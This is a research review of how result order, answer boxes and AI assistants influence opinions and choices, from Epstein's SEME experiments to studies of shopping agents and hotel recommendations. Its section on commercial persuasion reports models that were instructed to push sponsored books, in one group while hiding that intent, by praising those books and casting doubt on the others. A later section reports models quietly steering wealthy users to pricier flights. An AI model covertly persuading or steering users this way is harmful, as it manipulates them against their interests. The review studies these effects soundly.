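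Epstein and colleagues concluded that only alternating the results removes the effect completely, much as an equal-time rule does for candidates on television. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the alternating list was the control condition. It favoured neither candidate, so there was no favoured side for people to move toward. People who saw it still changed their minds. In the 2015 online experiment, Gillard's vote in this group rose from 48% to 54%, perhaps because the pages in her favour were more convincing.

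The 2017 experiments also cast doubt on the claim that almost nobody notices the bias. Epstein's group does not ask about bias directly, to avoid suggesting the idea. It asks whether anything about the results bothered participants and then searches the replies for words such as "biased" or "slanted". By this test, 8.1% of participants noticed the bias without a warning. The figure was only 21.5% with the banner and 23.4% with the labels, even though both groups had a warning at the top of the page. The test evidently misses most of the people who were warned, and Epstein and colleagues call its result a lower bound.

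Among participants who got no warning, those who noticed the bias moved further toward the favoured candidate than those who did not, with a VMP of 67.9% against 36.8%. The difference was small among participants who were warned. Epstein and Robertson had also found in 2015 that people who noticed the bias moved further, and suggested that people trust the order of search results so much that they take a bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. Alternatively, the people who noticed may have taken the task most seriously and so absorbed more of what they read.

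### Opinions on other topics

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same design on three questions unrelated to candidates: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. All 1,137 participants had said they held no strong beliefs on their topic. The number of people choosing the favoured view rose by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation. The net shift was about 13%, 15% and 10% of the people shown biased lists.

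Here too, the effect was larger in one direction than the other. On an 11-point scale, the list against AI moved people 1.6 points toward its side, while the list in favour of AI moved them by less than 0.4 points.

The smallest shift came on the topic that participants knew best. They rated their familiarity with the arguments about sexual orientation at 7.3 out of 10, compared with roughly 3 to 4 for AI and fracking. This fits the pattern in hotels and ballots, where position mattered less to better-informed people. In the 2015 online experiment, VMP was 38.7% for people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% for those who knew more. But the pattern did not always hold. The difference in India was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and in 2017 familiarity seemed to strengthen the effect of the list that favoured Miliband.

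The data for the 2024 paper are from March 2016. Epstein and Li argue that search engines have changed little since then, but they also call for repeating the study with present-day participants. They did not measure whether the new opinions lasted. They cite many studies that they say partially or fully replicated SEME, including one by Draws and colleagues, who found no effect of ranking on the measure they had planned to use.

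### What people read and what they read first

A biased list could change a person's mind in two ways. An exposure effect shifts them toward the view that makes up most of what they have read, while an order effect on belief shifts them toward the view they read first. Putting both sides on the first page should largely solve the problem if exposure causes the shift, but if order causes it, whichever side comes first on that page would still have an advantage.

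The SEME experiments cannot separate the effect of the order of results from the effect of the arguments in them. In the British experiment, the first 15 results all favoured one candidate. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 paper from Epstein's group on answer boxes and voice assistants, participants with an ordinary list clicked on 4.25 results on average. Someone who opened four results from the top of the British list would have read only one side. If they then preferred that side, they were responding to the arguments they had read, and the order of those four pages need not have influenced them.

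In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of order. They chose five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and recruited 364 people with only mild views. Each person saw ten results, with as many in favour as against. The researchers varied only how strongly the ranking favoured one side, at three levels. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which guards against picking out the most striking subgroup afterwards.

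Most participants changed their attitude after searching, but the amount of change did not differ significantly between the three levels of ranking bias (p = 0.19). A non-significant result can mean too little data, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. It was 8.56 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were more than eight times as likely if the ranking made no difference as if it did. But the more one-sided the pages a person opened, the more their attitude changed, with a correlation of 0.34.

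The evidence for exposure over order is weaker than it looks because Draws and colleagues recorded how much each person's attitude changed but not in which direction. Suppose everybody moves one point after reading. With a balanced ranking, half move up and half down. With supporting pages ranked first, three quarters move up and one quarter down. The order has changed the direction for a quarter of the people, but the average amount of change is one point in both cases, so the planned test would find no effect.

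When the researchers split the results by direction, the groups differed. They had not planned this analysis, and a researcher who tries several unplanned comparisons will often find a difference somewhere, so this result counts for less than the main test. But SEME is about this comparison, so the experiment leaves open whether the order of results has an effect.

The evidence for exposure also has a weakness, because participants chose which pages to open. Someone already inclined to turn against zoos may have opened mostly critical pages and then changed their mind. In that case, their reading would be a sign of the change as well as a cause of it. A correlation of 0.34 also accounts for only about 12% of the differences between people.

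Independent researchers have found SEME-like effects on other subjects, including medical treatments and vaccination, but Draws and colleagues point out that in all the earlier experiments, most results on the first page favored one view. One of these experiments, by White and Horvitz, compared lopsided first pages with balanced ones in random order. That comparison changes both what people read and what they read first, so, as with Epstein's work, it is unclear which of the two caused the effect.

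Epstein's own explanation is closer to the inference route, where people treat a high place as a sign of quality. He argues that most searches are for simple facts and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to trust the top result and carry that trust over to questions that have no single right answer. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes an experiment in which the answers to simple questions appeared at random places in the list. Biased political results then had less influence. This is good evidence that habits matter, but the habit could be either trusting the top results or looking mainly at them. People who have just had to search for an answer in seventh place may well look further down the next list, and so read more of the other side.

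### One result in a box

A featured snippet is a passage from a web page that a search engine displays in a highlighted box above the other results, so that users can read an answer without clicking. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, tested how a single snippet affects users' attitudes when the rest of the page is balanced.

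In one study, 182 people without strong views saw a results page on school uniforms, intellectual property rights or whether obesity is a disease. A snippet at the top favored one side, and the nine results below it alternated between the two sides. People tended to move toward the snippet's side and to add its kind of reasoning to their own justification. For example, if the snippet gave better grades as a reason for school uniforms, people became more likely to argue from what works than from what is fair.

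Unlike Draws and colleagues, Bink and colleagues measured the direction of change, so their study gives clearer evidence that presentation can move opinions on a balanced page. But it does not show that first place alone is enough. For each topic, the same four pages filled the first four places, and the researchers changed which one came first and appeared in the snippet box. That result was both higher and more prominent than the others, and it was the only one with a full passage to read on the results page. Some people may have read little else, and so may not have seen a balanced set of views.

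The finding about reasoning deserves some caution because participants may have repeated arguments they remembered from a few minutes earlier without being persuaded by them. After searching, they saw their earlier justification and could add any new arguments that had come to mind.

### From the laboratory to an election

In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung wrote that they had expected Epstein and Robertson's original experiments to be mostly noise, but changed their minds when they looked at the data. All 60 comparisons between candidates, ratings and lists went in the predicted direction.

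Gelman and Fung objected to applying the results to real elections. Participants gave an opinion, were told to read about the candidates, and then gave their opinion again, so they could reasonably assume that the researchers expected them to update it. The lists were also far more lopsided than real search results, since a reader had to reach the fourth or fifth page to find anything strongly in favour of the other candidate. In a campaign, people also hear from television, newspapers, friends and the candidates themselves. Epstein had written that repeated searches over weeks would undoubtedly have a larger effect than the one in the laboratory. Gelman and Fung thought that an artificially strong manipulation, tested in isolation, did not support that claim.

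Real voters also choose their own search words, whereas everybody in the British experiment got results for the same fixed query. A person who types "Cameron failures" will get a different list from one who types "Cameron achievements". The experiments also measured what people said they would do, minutes after reading, and Epstein and Robertson admit that they cannot rule out an effect that fades within hours. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a 2025 paper, Epstein's group argues that several exposures to similarly biased content cause increasingly large shifts. That would answer part of the objection, but a shift that grows with repetition could still fade before polling day.

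The Indian experiment is the best guide to what might happen in a real election. A net 3.6% of participants moved toward the favoured candidate. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, as in Epstein and Robertson's example, the same shift would move about 0.3% of all voters. If those voters all left the same rival, the gap between the two candidates would change by 0.6 percentage points. This rough estimate assumes that every undecided voter sees one heavily biased list and that the change lasts until they vote.

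A change of 0.6 points could still decide an election such as Australia's in 2010, where Epstein and Robertson give the margin as 0.24%. They also cite a 2007 study by DellaVigna and Kaplan, which estimated that the arrival of the Fox News television channel moved between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. Epstein and Robertson call the Fox effect small next to SEME, but on the Indian figures it is at least as large, and unlike SEME it was estimated from real votes.

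Epstein went much further in his Senate testimony, saying that Google shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and that, without monitoring, it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in the 2024 presidential election. His institute records the search results and other content shown on thousands of volunteers' computers, and he presents these records as evidence of political bias.

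Records like these could show that results lean to one side, but not how many people changed their vote. The only evidence on that comes from the experiments, with all the problems above. A lean in the results also would not prove that anyone at Google intended it, as Epstein and Robertson themselves noted in 2015. Search engines rank pages partly by popularity, so a candidate with more popular pages may rise to the top without any decision by the company, gain some supporters, and rise a little further as a result.

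## Does order still matter when an AI assistant recommends in conversation?

In the search experiments, people had thirty links and decided for themselves which to open. When someone asks an assistant for a recommendation, it mentions only one to three options and says why each might suit them.

The shorter list should weaken the attention route. Few travellers scroll to the twentieth hotel, but a user who asks how to spend the evening will probably read all three suggestions. The assistant's reasons should weaken the inference route. On a page of links, the order is almost the only sign of which result is best, but an assistant can explain that the series suits a tired person, so the user doesn't have to guess. The order of evidence could still matter, perhaps more than before, because the user reads or hears every description one after another.

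An assistant also has a kind of influence that a page of links lacks, because one model chooses the options, describes them and puts them in order. On a search page, each summary comes from a different website, and people can skip the advertisements. In a conversation, users see no independent description to compare with the assistant's. If the assistant names only one option, there is no order, and its influence comes from which option it picks. People were getting used to single answers well before chat assistants spread. According to figures in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 43.9% in 2016 to 64.8% in 2020.

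### Place against persuasion

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the effect of an option's position with the effect of what an assistant writes about it. In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the books each person saw and promoted them as if they were sponsored. Because these books were picked at random, they were as good as the others on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

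The search group used ordinary search results, with ten books per page and the two sponsored ones at the top. Everyone else talked to an assistant running on one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The assistant showed books in a swipeable carousel. Each catalogue search gave the model five books, with the sponsored one first.

The assistant treated the four chat groups differently. For the carousel group, it described all the books neutrally. For the persuasion group, the researchers instructed it to talk people into choosing sponsored books. The label group got the same persuasion, but the researchers warned people beforehand that the assistant would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label beside it. For the hidden-intent group, the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade people and hide that it was doing so.

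| Group | Picked a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Change in people keeping their book once they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | Down 1.2 points (not significant) |
| Carousel | 26.8% | 10.7% | Down 3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | Down 5.2 points |
| Label | 55.5% | 39.9% | Down 5.0 points |
| Hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | Down 5.2 points |

Place made only a small difference. The search group's 22.4% could easily be chance. The carousel group's 26.8% was clearly above 20%, but the 4.4-point gap between the groups was not significant. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 points in favour of the search page to almost 13 in favour of the carousel, so the experiment does not show that the two are equal.

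The carousel result is still a position effect, because the book in first place was chosen at random. That book got 26.8% of the choices, while the other four places got about 18.3% each. Readers therefore chose the first book nearly 50% more often than a book further along, a relative gain similar to a hotel's on Expedia when it moves from the middle of the list to the top.

The persuasion group saw the same kind of row with the sponsored book in the same place, and 61.2% picked a sponsored book. The model's sales talk therefore added about 34 points, roughly five times the 7 points that first place alone added over chance. The five models did not differ significantly in any group.

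Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models promoted the sponsored books. In the persuasion group, the models used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all the sponsored books and almost none of the others. They were 65 percentage points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the user's tastes. They were also 55 points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to describe it flatly, giving no reason to be interested. The models rarely made outright false claims.

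Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model cast more doubt on the other books or described them in less detail. Praise for the sponsored book was less strongly linked to that choice. These are only correlations, because the models decided what to write as each conversation went along, and some users may have been easier to persuade from the start. The models also praised nearly every sponsored book, which left little variation for detecting an effect of praise.

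Much of this is salience, because the assistant describes some options more fully than others. Sponsored books got descriptions 67 words longer than the others in the persuasion group, but only 29 words longer in the hidden-intent group. The hidden-intent group picked sponsored books 20 points less often, and the difference in description length statistically accounts for about 11 of those points. Writing more about one option may therefore influence the user more than moving it up the list.

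The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that when an assistant offers a handful of books and tries hard to sell one of them, its words affect choices far more than the book's position does. The experiment did not test an assistant with no instruction to sell anything, which may describe its options much more evenly. The design also limited how much position could matter. Every page of search results had its own sponsored books at the top, so the figures could not reflect the habit of never leaving the first page, which is a large part of the position effect in ordinary search.

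### What people noticed, and what they did once they knew

Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion group reported any bias or promotion, but 80% of the books those people named were sponsored. In the search and carousel groups, about 11% reported bias, but they identified the sponsored books little better than chance, so many of them were probably guessing.

Salvi and colleagues combined the two steps into one score, the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who reported no bias. The score was 17.9% in the persuasion group and 9.5% in the hidden-intent group. It was 35.1% in the label group, even though everyone there had read a warning and seen the labels.

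The researchers had predicted that the warning and label would reduce the effect. The label group picked sponsored books 5.7 points less often than the persuasion group, but this difference was not significant. The margin of error runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so a useful reduction is still possible. The comparison is also slightly weaker than one within a single experiment, because the persuasion group took part in January and the label group in February. Even so, more than half of the people given a clear warning chose a book the assistant was promoting, which matters for disclosure laws that rely on such labels.

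Only 39.9% of the label group reported any bias, which is puzzling. Some may have seen the labels but not counted them as bias, since a shop that marks its advertisements is being open about them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not connect it to the assistant's arguments. The models also sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take one dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book hardly changed in the search group, but it fell by 3.2 percentage points in the carousel group and by about 5 in each of the other three.

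A fall of 5 points is larger than it looks, because only about 152 of the 404 people in the persuasion group kept their book at first. Of those, 26, or about one in six, then switched to the dollar. Five people switched the other way.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced real conviction, since people who had heard a sales pitch valued their books as much as everyone else did. But about two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. People who care little about a choice are easy to persuade and have little to regret afterwards. The five books in each row were also close substitutes, because they all came from the same search for what the user had asked for. The researchers say it is an open question whether the results would hold for expensive purchases such as electronics or financial products.

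### One answer instead of a list

Epstein's group studied single answers before chat assistants became common. The participants in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* were again Americans choosing between Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about. In one experiment, the search results alternated between the two candidates, but 119 people also saw an answer box above the results. It contained an explicit claim that one candidate was better and criticism of the other. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 38.6%, which would mean that about 19 of 100 undecided voters switched if they began evenly split.

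The box changed votes without significantly changing how much people liked or trusted the candidates. Epstein's group attributes this to the box containing almost no information. That may be right, but the result also suggests that people were following a recommendation more than changing their minds about the candidates. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

When the search results below already favoured the same candidate, the box added very little. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people with the box clicked on about a fifth fewer results, so a confident answer at the top seems to make people check less for themselves.

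The group's largest experiment used a simulated voice assistant called Dyslexa. Its 1,138 participants picked questions about the two candidates from a list and heard spoken answers. When every answer favoured the same candidate, VMP was 43.8% after one answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. Only 4.9% of people who heard a single biased answer reported bias, compared with 40.7% of those who heard six. When the second answer favoured the other candidate, at most 7.1% reported bias, and VMP was still 59.2% with four answers and 50.0% with six.

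These experiments varied what the assistant said, but did not vary the order of the options separately. In one example, listeners heard that Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States, while his opponent, Bill Shorten, wanted more trade with Russia and China. Other listeners heard the same answer with the names exchanged. The favoured candidate's name came first, but Americans who knew nothing else about the two men had an obvious reason to prefer the one who wanted closer ties with their country. The results therefore show how much a one-sided answer can influence listeners who have no other information.

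In the earlier search experiments, people who noticed the bias moved further toward the favoured candidate than people who didn't. With the answer box above balanced results, people who noticed the bias moved much less, with a VMP of 12.5% against 44.4% for those who didn't. Four one-sided spoken answers produced the same pattern (21.7% against 75.0%), but with six answers there was almost no difference. Epstein's group thinks that people's habit of trusting the top of a list does not extend to an answer outside a list. If so, part of the effect of first place on a search page may not carry over to conversation. But the numbers are small (only 23 people noticed the bias in the answer box), and the result with six answers does not fit this explanation.

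### Being named at all

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, studied what people do on the web after an assistant mentions a brand. They used volunteers' browsing records, linked to the same people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For each mention, they compared the person's behaviour over the following seven days with their behaviour two, three and four weeks earlier.

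The main difficulty in measuring the effect of a mention is that assistants often mention brands people already use. Someone who asks about a Netflix download will visit Netflix anyway. Visits to the brand's own site were already above their usual level in the three days before an average mention, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the assistant's effect. Iannelli and Ai therefore focused on people who had not recently searched for the brand or visited its pages.

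When an assistant recommended a brand to one of these people, the share who searched for it on Google rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. Visits to the brand's own site rose by 2.4 points, and visits to its pages at retailers rose by 1.0 point. A passing mention had less than half the effect. Searches and visits barely changed for brands of the same kind not named in the same answer, which makes it less likely that the increases came only from users being in the mood to shop.

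The order in which the answer named the brands seemed to make no difference. Searches rose by 2.1 points for the brand named first, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for later ones. Iannelli and Ai conclude that being named matters, regardless of position. This fits the idea that people read short answers in full.

But the assistants did not name brands in random order, so other differences between the brands could hide any effect of position. The figures also count every mention, even passing references to products the user already had. The records do not show purchases, either. A user who reads about three running watches can search for all three, and their order might still affect which one the user buys. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells analysis of how assistants mention brands, and they do not disclose how many people they tracked.

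Even with those doubts, the findings make it important to know which options an assistant mentions. Lesser-known brands did not gain more from a mention than famous ones. If assistants mostly name what is already popular, their suggestions could make people's choices more alike.

### When agents choose

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied the extreme case, in which an AI agent makes the choice for the user. In the first study, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed, for each of 1,000 real users. The researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs.

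An agent that knew nothing about the user leaned toward pages with more followers. In this dataset, 12,353 people followed Eminem and 69 followed Edith Piaf. The tilt made people's choices less distinctive, but it was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. An agent with a description of the user leaned less than half as far toward popular pages and chose from a narrower range of topics.

In a second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents then picked the same number for them. Generic agents, which knew nothing about the person, chose items that were far more popular than people's own picks, by about two standard deviations. Personalised agents, which had a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT, chose less popular items than the person had. Their choices were also somewhat more similar to one another. The claim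 that agents make people more alike therefore holds clearly for generic agents, but the two studies disagree about personalised ones.

When agents chose one item at a time instead of all at once, their selections usually became less varied. Choosing one at a time is closer to how a conversation works, since a user asks for a film, watches it and asks again next week. But the people in these studies could not reject what the agent chose. Matz and colleagues leave open whether people who get suggestions but make the final decision themselves would end up with equally narrow tastes.

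### Experiments on order alone

Very few experiments seem to have changed only the order of an assistant's options and recorded what people chose. The carousel group in the e-book experiment comes closest. The first book was chosen at random and the descriptions were neutral, so the 7 points above chance are a fairly clean estimate of the advantage of being first in a row of five.

Matz and colleagues also varied order in their second study, showing each person the 150 items in random order, in an order ChatGPT had chosen for a general audience, or in one it had chosen for that person. Order made almost no difference to how popular or varied people's choices were, apart from a small difference in popularity between the random and personalised orders. This is weak evidence about position effects, because the researchers did not report whether people picked items near the top more often. A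 film could gain a lot from a high place while the overall mix of popular and obscure films stayed the same. People also chose a dozen items and could browse the whole catalogue, so they had less reason to settle for the first thing they saw.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared AI shopping agents with a group of people. Most of the AI models were sensitive to product order, sometimes extremely so. Order changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, which was not significant. A lower price changed their choices by more than 9 points, which was not significant either. Since the experiment could not detect an effect of that size, it would also miss a position effect as large as those on many ballots.

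None of these experiments presented options in running text or speech, as assistants often do. The simplest direct test would be to shuffle an assistant's suggestions in real conversations without changing their descriptions. Speech would need a separate test because listeners cannot glance back at the first suggestion and may remember the last one best, which could give the last one the advantage.

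## Does an assistant's order express a stable judgement?

When an assistant lists the series before the novel, the user may assume it compared the two and judged the series better. For that to be true, the order has to depend on the options and on what the user asked for. The series should still come first if the assistant reads about the novel first, or if the user asks the same question an hour later.

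The order an assistant reads its options in matters because many recommendations start from a list that someone else made. An assistant looking for a hotel may run a search, read the results and recommend one or two. If the model tends to pick whatever is near the top, the search engine's order partly determines the recommendation, and the user has no way to tell.

### When the options arrive in a different order

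In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what AI models buy when they shop for people. Each page showed eight similar products, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The researchers told the model that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to choose what would suit a typical person. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

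The table shows how often each model would pick from each place if all eight products were identical, calculated from the published estimates. If place made no difference, each place in the top row would get 12.5% of the picks and the bottom row as a whole would get 50%.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first from left | 11% | 37% | 13% |
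| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

All three models favoured the top row, but each favoured a different part of it. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and raise it by about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

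People neglect the bottom of a page partly because they never reach it, but these models received the whole page as a single image. Position still affected the models' choices when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list. In that list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

Allouah and colleagues found that telling models to ignore position made no substantial difference to the position effect. Telling them both to ignore position and to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price, but some position effect remained.

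A software update can reverse the position effect. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured those in the top row. A shopper using the same assistant could therefore have got different recommendations after the update, even though the products were the same.

### Close calls and clear winners

Position matters most when the options are hard to tell apart. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, 17 models each compared pairs of products in two browser tabs. When the products differed in rating and price, order had a statistically significant effect on only 4 models. When the researchers matched the ratings, order had a significant effect on 13, and most of these favored the product they viewed second. But GPT-4.1 Nano picked the first product nearly every time in every version of the test.

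The paper contrasts these results with the modest order effects in people. But its 30 human participants saw only the pairs that differed in rating and price, and most models showed no clear order effect on those pairs either. The study therefore does not show whether people would also rely on order when the ratings are equal.

GPT-4o behaved similarly in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, where it recommended one of two matched headphones, at least one of which usually had an extra selling sentence. It chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of those where the sentence had little effect on its choice.

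The same audit measured how much more the first product listed could cost before it lost its advantage. When the products and prices were identical, every model nearly always chose the first. For the models that responded strongly to price, a premium of 3.2% or less was enough to cancel the advantage. The premium needed was 14% for GPT-4o mini and above 80% for two small models, Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which barely responded to price.

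For the price-sensitive models, position therefore works mostly as a tie-breaker. This does no harm when two products really are equal, since the model has to choose one of them. But a user may take the first suggestion as the better one, when the order doesn't reflect that judgement.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked 12 models to recommend one of five invented hotels, with ratings, prices and other features assigned at random. The models ranged from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the newest in any of these experiments. On average, the 12 models recommended a hotel listed second 2.1 percentage points less often than one listed first, and a hotel listed fifth 3.7 points less often.

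This average advantage of roughly 3 points is misleading, because most of the models were nearly neutral and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a first-place advantage of about 26 points. Each model faced the same number of main trials, so Gemini 2.0 Flash alone would account for about 2.2 points of the average, and the other eleven models must have averaged less than one point.

The same experiment gives the best evidence that a hotel's merits affect models' choices. Hotels with the highest rating were chosen 31.6 points more often than those with the lowest, and the most expensive were chosen 30 points less often than the cheapest. Baig and colleagues estimate that first place was worth about $12 a night, compared with $126 for the top rating. An assistant that puts a cheap, well-reviewed hotel above an expensive, poorly reviewed one is probably responding to price and reviews, but its order for two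 similar hotels is much weaker evidence of a stable judgement.

Models differ in how much weight they give the same facts. An environmental certificate raised a hotel's chances by 0.2 points with one model and by 29.9 with another. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, against about 25% for the other two models. A user who switches assistants may therefore get a different order.

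Models also miss small differences that should decide their choice. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1% of the time. They made fewer mistakes when the gap was larger.

### A list of 48 songs

In a long list, position seems to affect people's choices more than models' choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, AI agents saw 48 song titles in random order and each chose four whose lyrics they would read. The agents ran on 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. When agents could not see what others had picked, most models chose about evenly from all 48 positions. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured the early ones.

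The human data come from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to listen to. They favoured songs near the top of the list far more than most of the models did. The paper suggests that limited attention is the reason, since people can't examine a list of 48 titles thoroughly. It treats the comparison as rough, because the people heard music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four.

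The models were more sensitive than people to popularity. In another condition, each agent could see how many times earlier agents had recommended each song. The titles were still in random order, but every model's recommendations shifted away from those it had made independently. By the paper's measure, the shift was on average about nine times as large as the one in Music Lab.

Listing the songs by popularity usually made the shift larger. With that ordering, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later ones better than the songs' appeal in the independent condition did, in all 13 models. GPT-5 stayed fairly close to its independent choices, with a correlation of 0.82. For Gemma 3 4B the correlation was only 0.12, so a song's success depended almost entirely on whether it happened to be recommended early.

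An assistant that browses the web encounters many signals of this kind, such as review counts and "best seller" claims. In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. The researchers assigned the badge at random, though on a real site it might be a fair sign of quality. Sellers can also exploit these tendencies by rewording their listings to suit the models.

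### Asking the same question again

Baig and colleagues tested whether models make consistent recommendations by showing 11 models the same 108 sets of hotels five times each, with the usual amount of randomness in text generation. Eight models recommended the same hotel from a given set every time. The least consistent, a small model called Phi-3 mini, gave its most common answer 81% of the time.

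Rewording the request also changed little. The estimated effects of rating and price typically varied by about 1.5 points or less across nine versions of the question.

Consistency doesn't prove that a model is judging the hotels. The repeated tests reused the same sets of cards, so a model that always chose the first card would look perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a perfect consistency score, even though it gave a large advantage to first place.

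A fixed set of five hotels is also an easy test. A user who asks what to do this evening provides no list, so the assistant has to choose the options as well as their order. A series it ranked first could be third when the user asks again, or missing altogether. This could happen even if the assistant always gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question.

### Who is asking, and who is paying

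Some changes in the order are what the user wants. In the hotel experiment, the environmental certificate was worth about $65 a night when the travellers had said that sustainability mattered to them, but only $37 when the request came from a family on a budget. In both cases, the users had told the assistant what they cared about. An order that depends on something the user did not offer as a reason is harder to defend.

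A user's wealth, for example, can change what an assistant recommends. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested models with invented users who asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income ones. Both groups had made the same request, so richer travellers' likely preference for comfort doesn't justify the difference. The models rarely mentioned any trade-off and usually offered the more expensive flight without saying that a cheaper one was available.

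Giving a specific price limit did the most to reduce the gap between rich and poor users, and almost eliminated it for most of the capable models. Preferences expressed in words did much less. For example, asking for the most comfortable flight raised the price for both groups and left a gap between them.

Guessing what users want from their income is easier to justify when the request is vague. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, sent nearly a million queries to AI models using 320 invented user profiles. When the models chose from the same venues, they recommended more expensive and less popular places to users with higher incomes, and more expensive places to tourists than to local residents.

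A good human guide might also use a visitor's apparent budget to choose a restaurant, but the visitor can usually see the guide doing it. An assistant's user sees only one list and has no reason to suspect that someone else would get a different one. The effects could also add up for businesses. Chen and colleagues simulated widespread reliance on these recommendations and found that visits and spending would shift from chains and fast food toward independent and full-service restaurants.

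A sponsor's interest is a more serious problem, because a commission is no evidence of whether an option suits the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of an earlier study of sponsored recommendations in 1,200 trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the model's rate of recommending the sponsored option by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

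This suggests that the size of the commission had little effect on the model, which could still have favoured options because they were sponsored. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and more capable ones may follow a company's commercial instructions more closely. In the e-book experiment, models instructed to sell did so very effectively. In the mock shop, where nobody had told the models to favour sponsors, a "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced a product's chances.

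The main result of *Just Ask for a Table* is that a user's thirty-token request for a table (roughly twenty words) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This may work because a table makes it harder to describe one option warmly and leave out the price of another.

### Separating judgement from position

Shuffling the options and asking again can show whether a model's preference is stable, just as it can for a person's. Suppose a model picks the series over the novel 80% of the time when the series comes first, and 60% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, and the 20-point gap is the effect of position. Another model might pick the series 100% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Its average is also 70%, but position affects it three times as much.

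Testing every order quickly becomes impractical, because five options can appear in 120 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. Rotation needs only five lists to put each of five hotels in each place once, much as some election officials rotate names between precincts. However, a simple rotation keeps most of the same hotels next to each other, so it can't remove the effect of reading about a hotel straight after a much worse one.

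Checking one answer is manageable, since rotating five hotels takes five requests to the model instead of one. Measuring a position effect precisely takes far more. If a model picks an option in half of 24 trials, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* used 24 trials for each pair of products at each price, which came to 1,152 trials for one selling sentence on one model and 113,472 for the whole audit. Baig and colleagues calculated that 3,024 trials would reliably detect a first-place advantage of about 2.9 points but could miss a smaller one. Because an update can reverse a model's tendencies, auditors would also have to repeat the work for each new version.

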